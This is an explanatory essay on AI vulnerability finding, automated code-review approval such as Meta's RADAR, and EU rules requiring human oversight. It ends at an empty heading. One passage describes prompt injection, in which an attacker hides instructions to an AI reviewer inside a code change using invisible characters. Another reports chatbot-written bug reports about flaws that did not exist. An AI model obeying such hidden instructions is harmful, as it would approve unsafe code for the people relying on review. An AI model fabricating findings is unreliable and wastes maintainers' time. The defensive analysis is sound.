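A claim that a program has a bug is often easier to settle than a claim that a post broke the rules, because anyone can run the program and see whether it fails. That makes bug finding a better candidate for automation than content moderation, and language models have become very good at it since 2025. But the volunteers and small teams who maintain much of the world's software now receive bug reports faster than they can check them.

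A bug is a fault that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. It is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, for example to steal data. A bug finder has to locate the faulty code, work out what would trigger the fault, and judge how much harm it could do.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

The oldest automatic way to find bugs is static analysis, which checks code against written rules without running it. For instance, the programming language C has a function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. A rule might flag every use of that function. This would catch real errors, but it would also flag many harmless uses where the programmer had already checked the length. Static analysis misses any type of bug that nobody has written a rule for.

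A classifier learns to find bugs from past defects. Researchers collect functions (small named blocks of code) that programmers have repaired, label the old versions vulnerable, and train a model to distinguish them from harmless functions. The model then scores new code much as a comment filter scores comments. The classifier usually processes one function at a time, so it can't detect whether another part of the program prevents the problem.

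A language model agent can read the whole program and run it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* describes one such product, Anthropic's Claude Security, which follows data from file to file and gives each finding a severity rating, a confidence level and instructions for reproducing the problem. An agent can test a possible bug by writing and running a short script to trigger it, then discard the finding if the bug doesn't appear.

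Programmers call a script that triggers a bug a reproducer. When a rule or a classifier gives only a warning, someone has to check it by reading the code. With a reproducer, they can run the script and watch the failure happen, so the model's confidence and calibration no longer matter. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, says in Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a working demonstration is "basically job done" for an engineer.

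No single test can prove that code is free of bugs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. An agent tries only the few that look likely to expose a bug.

A program may still have many vulnerabilities after a model's search finds few. One example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Anthropic's much-publicised Mythos model had found just one vulnerability in it. In October, the release announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) fixed 22, one of which was serious enough to bring the release forward. Some of these flaws may be in code that programmers added after May, but probably not all of them are.

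### Detectors that failed on realistic code

For years, classifiers seemed to work better than they did. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tested several on BigVul, a popular collection of labelled functions, and on PrimeVul, a more realistic collection that they built. The table gives their results for StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

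| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws missed when false alarms are capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% |

The detector's accuracy rose slightly even though it became almost useless. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in the PrimeVul test were vulnerable, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 97.3% of the time, more often than StarCoder2. The last column, which is closer to what a developer cares about, caps false alarms at 0.5% of the harmless functions, or about 126. At that limit, the retrained model would miss 623 of the 695 vulnerable functions.

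Several flaws in the BigVul dataset made the models look better than they were. Its makers labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but programmers often tidy up surrounding code in the same change, so only about a quarter of those labels were right. About 13% of the vulnerable functions in the test data had exact copies in the training data. The data was also usually split at random, so a model could train on later code and be tested on earlier code.

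Ding and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which often differ by a line or two. StarCoder2 labelled both correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both harmless in 88.3%. It had apparently learned what vulnerable code tends to look like, but not what makes it vulnerable. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on these pairs, even when it reasoned step by step.

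*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) reported that the F1 scores of earlier detectors fell by about 73% on real-world code, and by 54% even after retraining. These detectors labelled code without running it, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, which can run code to check for a suspected bug.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, the first large test of agents that both find and repair bugs. Organisers planted bugs in real open-source software. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to work without human help.

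According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Planting bugs lets the organisers measure sensitivity, because they know which bugs the systems missed. In ordinary software, nobody knows how many bugs are left. The seven systems together found 54 of the planted bugs and missed nine, so someone who used only one system should expect to find fewer.

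The systems also found 18 bugs that the organisers hadn't planted, which is better evidence of practical value. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java code and none in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, where a task was any success that earned points, such as proving that a bug existed, patching it, or correctly assessing someone else's bug report. The cost per bug was higher. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs, planted or real. A single team could probably spend less per bug, since all seven searched the same code. Even $5,000 is far less than the largest rewards that companies pay for serious vulnerabilities, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

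The finalists then turned to software in everyday use. By March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Thousands of findings and few fixes

AI companies have since searched far more code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in an academic benchmark, CyberGym, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The company's Project Glasswing uses such models to search important open-source programs. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

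| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which is much better than the classifiers did. That rate can't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most severe, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The 94% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix. The firms did not check 3,225 of the reports sent to maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms.

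Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step. Only a sixth of the candidate bugs have had an outside review. Fixing is slow too, and only about one in eight reported bugs has a known patch. A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted just 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, along with about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The two counts of fixes don't agree, but by either one most of the reported bugs remain open.

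VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly registered vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That inference is weak, because timely fixes would also have kept the number low.

In October, Anthropic responded to the bottleneck with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. Security testers had checked 97 findings that an early version rated high or critical. By Pogorelec's account, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Projects that sign up have to check the reports themselves.

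### curl's two floods

curl used to pay a bounty for reports of vulnerabilities. During 2025 and early 2026, it received more and more reports that a chatbot had written about flaws that didn't exist. Some described functions that were not in curl at all, according to the summary of a talk by Stenberg, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. The reports were long and looked thorough, so maintainers had to spend time disproving each one. At one point seven arrived within sixteen hours, as ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* relates.

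The same technology was already useful to people who checked its output. According to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. If curl had been able to enforce a ban on AI, it would therefore have missed real bug reports.

The curl project first tried several milder measures, which LWN describes. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People who were banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Curl finally stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send in rubbish.

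Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invented reports were no longer a problem by March, even though almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. But the models were also improving quickly, and curl's experience isn't enough to separate the two possible causes.

Good reports then arrived in large numbers too. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 11 April 2026, curl was receiving reports at a little over double the 2025 rate. One of that week's seven reports proved to be a vulnerability, and many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help check them. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains this process. Stenberg concedes that it gives attackers more time to use those flaws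 before a fix is out, but he says the main maintainers were too overloaded to carry on as before.

curl joined OSS Scanner that autumn and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with a reproducer. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

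Of the scanner's 45 findings in curl, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The security testers' much better result is consistent with this, because they looked at findings rated high or critical, whereas the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low. curl had also recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability.

Still, an engineer at Anthropic had used the same scanner in September to find one of the worst curl flaws in years. The report included a complete reproducible set-up, and curl's security team confirmed the problem within hours.

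### Costs that show and costs that don't

A false alarm costs a reviewer's time, while a missed vulnerability can cost users far more. If p is the chance that a report is right, H the harm that the vulnerability would do if nobody fixed it, and c the cost of checking, then a report is worth checking when

p × H > c.

Suppose checking a report takes two hours and costs $200. For a flaw that would do $50,000 of damage, a report is worth checking even if only one in 250 is right. For a flaw that would do $1,000 of damage, at least one in five has to be right, and at curl only one in nine of the scanner's reports was. This may be why Stenberg, who values AI reports in general, is thinking of leaving the programme if the findings remain so trivial. The ordinary bugs it found are worth something too, but he notes that no user had ever run into most of them.

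The formula assumes that a project can always buy more of reviewers' time. A volunteer team can't, so each weak report also delays a better one. Ding and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead developers to ignore real problems. A tool that reports every suspected bug may therefore leave users less safe than a more selective one.

When a scanner reports vulnerabilities that don't exist, maintainers soon get annoyed and complain. A bug that it misses can go unnoticed for years, until an attacker or another researcher finds it. A company that adjusts its scanner in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it report too little, without noticing that it is missing more real bugs.

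One way to test a scanner is to plant bugs in a program, as DARPA's competition did, and count how many it finds. Another is to run it on an old version of a program and count how many of the vulnerabilities discovered since then it finds. The second test works only if the model was not trained on information about the later fixes. Otherwise the test can overstate the model's ability, as earlier tests did with the old classifiers.

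### Deciding what the code should do

On this evidence, models can take over the search for bugs. They can also write and run the reproducer, which removes most invented bugs before anyone has to read a report. A failed search leaves the code unchanged, so a project loses little by automating this part completely, as long as nobody assumes the code has no bugs because the model found none.

A reproducer proves that a program behaves in a certain way, but not that the behaviour is wrong. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders "over €100", and a model shows that an order of exactly €100 gets none. Whether that is a bug depends on what the shop meant. A crash is usually clearer, but even a crash may not matter if it requires a combination of settings that nobody would use. Stenberg complains that models produce many such combinations. He also advises reporters to read the documentation first,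 because people often report behaviour that it describes.

Projects can write some of this knowledge down. OSS Scanner lets maintainers specify which inputs it should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity, so they don't have to repeat the same judgement for every report. Models can also use intentions that projects have already recorded. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues included protections that had silently stopped working. Such a fault may not cause a crash, and a model can detect it only if it has information showing that the protection should be on.

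Where the intended behaviour isn't written down, someone who knows the software has to supply it. Repairs also need that knowledge, because a patch can stop a reproducer from working by removing a feature that people need. Some of the scanner's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. The report that was completely wrong had the correct behaviour backwards, and applying its advice automatically would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

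## Code changes approved without a human reviewer: Meta's RADAR

Any code change, even a bug fix, can introduce a new bug, so most software companies have a colleague review each change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives two purposes for review, which are to find faults before users do and to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Review can also make programmers more careful, because they know someone will read their work.

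AI has made code much faster to write, but reviewers don't have more time to check it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the number of significant lines per change at Meta rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Together, these increases mean about three times as many lines per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

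Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a code change), which partly automates review. RADAR triages changes through several checks in a row. It approves some and adds them to the product without a human reviewer, and it sends the rest to people.

### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first identifies the author of the change, which at Meta is often a program. The simplest is a script that makes the same edit everywhere, such as replacing an outdated command. People approve the script once, and its changes then skip the later AI checks. A language model can also make bulk edits, but its output varies from place to place, so RADAR checks each change. A third source is RACER, an AI agent that follows prewritten instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code.

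Authors must also be eligible. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook's changes must have caused no failures in the live product, and people must have rejected or undone very few of them. RADAR also limits how many changes it takes from each runbook per day. Human authors need a place on a rota that deals with failures, and either a suitable job or a record of past changes. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

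RADAR then applies fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code subject to SOX (a US financial reporting law), and code that needs additional reviews. If a person wrote the change, the rules also exclude drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases.

Next, a model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. The default thresholds depend on the author:

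| Author | Changes that qualify | AI reads each change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | All, once people have approved the script | No |
| Language model or ordinary runbook | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Runbook with an established safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |

The threshold is strictest for changes written by people, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job, so its past changes are a good guide to its next one. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the risk score hardly matters, and relies on the next step instead.

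In that step, a language model reads the code for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting, comments, extra logging or the removal of unused code, and for risk signals, such as a bug, a security hole or high complexity. It approves a change only if every part is of a safe kind, there is no risk signal, and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report the calibration of these ratings, so it is unclear how often the model gives a faulty change an 8.

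The change must also pass automatic tests. If a program wrote it, RADAR then waits for a set time, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes the main checks can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

### What the risk score catches

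Meta developed the Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when a failure would be especially costly and few engineers are on duty. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the version then in use, a simple statistical model with about a dozen inputs, including how many files a change touches, how well its author knows them, and whether those files were involved in earlier incidents. The model could not read the code itself, so it might flag a harmless comment in a file linked to past incidents.

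Abreu and colleagues also trained language models, which can read the code, on past changes that had or hadn't caused severe incidents. The figures for the best one follow from its reported improvement over the simple model:

| Share of changes flagged | Severe incidents caught by the simple model | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

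The score has apparently improved since then. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes would cause incidents. The score flags 1,000 changes, including 12 of those 20, and leaves the other 8 among the remaining 9,000. About one in 83 flagged changes would cause an incident, compared with one in 1,125 of the others. The score therefore concentrates the risk well, even though 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes would not cause an incident.

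Whether people should still read the 9,000 unflagged changes depends on how many of the 8 harmful ones they would catch. If reviewers notice a quarter of harmful changes, they would stop two by reading all 9,000. The same hours would probably do more good on the 1,000 flagged changes. But reviewers would also find smaller faults among the 9,000 that the score isn't meant to predict.

The score may also become less reliable once review stops, because it was trained on changes that colleagues had normally read before release. If reviewers always caught a certain kind of mistake, that mistake never caused an incident, so the score was not trained to count it as risky. Without a reviewer, such mistakes could reach the product, so automating the review could itself cause a distribution shift. Meta could watch for this by having people review a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves.

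### A third of the reverts and a fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. On its busiest days it reviews 25,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

These figures don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it handles the changes that were safest to begin with. RADAR would look safer even if neither it nor human reviewers ever caught anything. If 20 of 10,000 changes were harmful and RADAR took the half with the lowest risk scores, then at the simple model's rate, about 17 harmful changes would be in the human reviewers' half and 3 in RADAR's. RADAR would appear more than five times as safe as people.

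Five times is much less than fifty, but RADAR doesn't select by risk score alone. It also excludes financial code and favours edits such as new comments, which can hardly cause an incident whoever reviews them. Some of the difference may come from the language model noticing real bugs, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the data. RADAR depends on sorting changes well, and sorting them this well is an achievement. Human reviewers still have to find the faults in the difficult changes that RADAR passes to them, which is a different skill.

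Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the lack of random assignment as a threat to validity and note that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout. Reverts and incidents are also imperfect measures of harm. Developers sometimes revert a change as a precaution, or fix a fault without anyone recording an incident. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

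The rates may also be too low because they count every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land, and a change that never goes live can't cause an incident. If none of the 204,000 went live, the rates among landed changes would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. People probably approved many of the 204,000, so the true correction should be smaller.

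Meta also relaxed its threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe. Their evidence is weak. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but none from before it, and their safety figures cover the whole rollout, so an increase in incidents after the change might not show up in them.

The median time to close a change also reportedly fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure most likely means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%. Either way, simple changes would probably have closed faster than others even with a human reviewer.

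A better test would be to send a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers before release. The faults they found would indicate what RADAR had missed in the other half.

### Incidents from unreviewed changes

Changes that RADAR reviewed have caused some incidents, though Meta doesn't publish the number. If other changes caused 20 incidents per 10,000, a fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents among the 535,290. In a footnote, Adams and colleagues report that experts examined all the incidents. The wording seems to mean that the experts judged a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This supports RADAR, but the experts were judging in hindsight and the footnote gives no details. RADAR permanently blocks some runbooks because they caused incidents.

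Vercel, which hosts websites, gives more detail in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. ("PRs" are pull requests, the usual name outside Meta for proposed code changes.) Its classifier, based on Google's Gemini, labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes need no reviewer. Changes to payments, security or infrastructure count as high risk, as does any change to 100 files or more. During the trial, Vercel had to revert one change because it caused an incident. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

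Vercel also offers a fairer comparison than Meta does, because both groups consisted of low-risk changes:

| Low-risk changes | Number | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 671 | 0 |
| Human review | 513 | 2 |

Two reverts are too few to show that skipping review is safer. If review made no difference, both would still fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. The true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.4% in the reviewed group. The groups may also have differed, since authors could still ask for a review and may have done so when they were unsure.

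Other companies' records are harder to interpret. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the marketing software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. If 20 in 10,000 changes are harmful, 500 ordinary changes would cause no incident 37% of the time. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from the software company Intercom, where AI approves over 19% of changes. Developers there reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but people may have given the AI easier work. Companies whose trials went badly also have less reason to write about them.

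The revert rate at the company that He and colleagues followed is a broader check because it covers all changes, not just the safest. That rate stayed flat, but output per developer doubled, so the number of reverts per developer also doubled.

### PyTorch, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, has adopted a version of RADAR. In a May playbook, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for a system that would approve changes only from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. The stated aim was to speed up easy reviews without lowering the standard. PyTorch did not accept AI-written code that nobody had reviewed into its main codebase. The system, called GreenLight, is now in use, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

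Vercel also restricts automatic approval to trusted authors, partly to guard against attack. A malicious author could hide instructions to the model in a proposed change, for example in invisible characters. Vercel removes such characters, and its classifier can only return "high" or "low". But Vercel concedes that no single defence is reliable, so changes from first-time contributors always go to a person. Under rules like these, automatic approval would do little for a project like curl, whose overload comes from strangers.

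Anthropic has changed its position on human approval. When it introduced its AI reviewer, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approval was "still a human call". By October 2026, the team behind its programming tool Claude Code was using a classifier to decide whether each change needed zero, one or two human approvals. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, always need human approval, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a post by a developer who writes as paddo. On 24 November, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, which can approve customers' changes if they allow it, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship*. Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) presents the product as a response to the growing queue of unreviewed changes.

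According to Wang, the number of changes added to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by a fifth. Unlike Meta's ratios, these figures cover the team's whole output, so they don't depend on which changes skipped review. But better models or tests could also explain the improvement. The team releases changes gradually and can quickly switch off new features, which limits the damage from faults that get through.

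Meta's RADAR can approve code, whereas OpenAI has given an AI the power to block it, as the title of Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) indicates. A mistaken block does less harm than a mistaken approval, because the engineer who wrote the code will notice it and object. InfoQ reports that OpenAI also has a way to automate approval while people still review risky changes.

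GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, argued in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers would "always own the merge button". Since September 2026, projects have been able to count approval by GitHub's AI assistant towards the number of approvals they require (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default.

### AI that reviews its own code

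In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. However, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, notes that the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies see review as a problem that AI can solve.

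The main risk of self-review is that the reviewer misses the same faults as the author. Suppose a model overlooks 20% of the faults in a set of changes. A second reviewer who independently overlooks 20% would reduce the share that gets through to 4%. Copies of the first model that overlook exactly the same faults would leave it at 20%, however many were used. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

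In Anthropic's process, several agents search each change for bugs and others vote on what they find. paddo objects that all of them are versions of Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. In paddo's tests, one Claude model failed the same two checks on a change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini passed them every time. paddo also counted 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice.

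These logs are weak evidence, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude itself judged which of the other models' findings were right. Most importantly, paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time, so some of the bugs may have turned up simply because the changes were reviewed again. Still, a second model is cheap, and the main drawback seems to be false alarms, since about a quarter of its findings were wrong.

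Running the code is another way to avoid shared blind spots, because a test doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends several kinds of test, including differential tests, which typically run two versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results. But if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may test for the wrong behaviour because it misunderstood the task. RADAR's risk score gives some protection against shared blind spots, because it can use a file's history as well as the code.

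More rounds of review don't necessarily help. One change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the AI reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. Anthropic also tests the reviewer on past incidents and accepts a modification only if it improves the reviewer's score. This is sensible, but it covers only the kinds of fault that someone has already noticed.

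### How much human reviewers catch

Defenders of automatic approval reply that human review was never very thorough. Vercel, which describes its old compulsory review as "theater", found before its trial that people approved over half of all changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Anthropic reports that only 16% of its changes received substantive comments before it introduced AI review, and 54% did afterwards.

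That goes too far, because a reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to say. A lack of comments also can't show how many mistakes authors avoided because they expected a colleague to read their code. But the argument is strong for small, routine changes, where a reviewer rarely finds anything and the author may wait a day for an answer.

Careless review is also a problem for systems like RADAR, because they send the riskiest changes to the same human reviewers. Vercel's incident shows that identifying a risky change doesn't help if a person approves it anyway. Partial automation makes the riskiest changes safer only if reviewers use the time they save to read them more carefully.

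There are some signs that they did at Vercel. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 25. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. But the share of high-risk changes that they approved after barely looking at them fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The new risk labels may also have prompted more comments about security without making reviewers better at finding faults.

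### Who still understands the code

Code review also spreads knowledge through the team, which even a perfect AI reviewer would not do. Adams and colleagues write that this loss is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They refer to a supporting network analysis but don't show it. The claim is plausible for changes to formatting and unused code, which teach a reader little. It becomes less plausible as the threshold rises and RADAR takes on changes that alter what the product does.

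Anthropic has gone further and says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). No single person knows every part of a large program, but it is more serious if nobody knows a particular part because one AI wrote it and another approved it. If that part fails and the AI can't repair it, an engineer has to learn how it works during the failure. Engineers who rarely read code may also become worse at it, as doctors might lose skills after relying on AI.

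At Vercel, 43% of low-risk changes still got a human review that the rules didn't require, and the company says some teams do this to share knowledge. PyTorch asks more of anyone who generates code without reading it. A named person has to understand the overall design and be accountable for the result, and the code has to stay in a separate component, behind a boundary that a person designed. If the component fails, the team can then discard it and have it rewritten without understanding every line, which would be much harder if the code were spread throughout a product.

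## Laws and rules that require a human decision

Meta, Vercel and Anthropic could choose which code changes a person must read. Hospitals and online platforms have less freedom in the European Union, where three laws require some human involvement in automated decisions. None of these laws requires a person to decide every case, though people sometimes describe them that way.

### Article 22: decisions based solely on automated processing

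The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies to organisations that use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right.

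There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Even under an exception, a fully automated decision can use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in either case. Vara's EU certification for clearing mammograms does not settle whether a screening programme meets these conditions. It is debatable whether Article 22 applies to such screening, because a "normal" result changes nothing in a woman's life. But a missed cancer can kill her, so a court could reasonably find the effect significant.

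An organisation can't escape Article 22 by hiring someone to approve whatever the software recommends. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If the reviewer "draws strongly" on the algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to remove a post, the decision still counts as solely automated. The phrase "draws strongly" comes from a 2023 judgment on credit scores. Read literally, it could also cover a doctor who nearly always follows an AI's advice, which would bring much advisory use of AI under Article 22.

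Under the same draft, removing a post can significantly affect someone, but only in some cases. The draft also treats the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, as authorising automated decisions on posts that users report. The Board adopted a final version in September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines 3/2025*.

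### Article 20: complaints about moderation

The DSA lets platforms automate the first decision but restricts automation when a user complains. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain about a removal, a suspension or a platform's refusal to act on something they reported. The platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, give reasons for its answer and tell the user about outside dispute bodies. Small companies are exempt.

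EU rules require platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This could mean that a person must read every complaint, but an article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that "supervision" seems to allow staff to oversee the system without examining each case. On that reading, Meta could let AI handle most appeals in the EU.

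The stricter reading would be expensive, which is one argument for the looser one, but it would not be impossible, and it would make the second decision more independent of the first. Users have made 165 million complaints under the DSA. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take about 8,000 years of full-time work. Spread over the time the right has existed, that is roughly 3,000 people across all platforms, a fifth of the number who reviewed posts for Facebook in 2023.

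Article 20 of the DSA doesn't normally protect readers who comment on a newspaper's website. The law's definition of an online platform excludes services where public posting is only a minor, ancillary feature. The standard example is a comment section below news articles. A reader whose comment a filter wrongly deletes therefore depends on the publisher's own rules.

### Article 14: oversight of high-risk systems

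Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the companies that make high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

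Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. A screening programme could therefore let AI clear mammograms alone and still comply with the article, as long as someone monitors the system and can switch it off.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields the Act lists, such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including most medical AI, the date is 2 August 2028.

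| Rule | Medicine | Content moderation | Ordinary code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with stricter conditions for health data | Some removals and account bans | No |
| DSA, Article 20 | No | Complaints to online platforms | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Most AI medical devices, from August 2028 | Generally no | No |

No comparable rule covers ordinary code review, because accepting a change to a program is not a decision about a particular person. Some industries have their own controls, such as financial reporting law, and Meta excludes code covered by that law from RADAR. The AI Act could also apply if a company used an AI reviewer's findings to evaluate its engineers, because the Act lists employment as a high-risk field.

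### Model providers' terms of use

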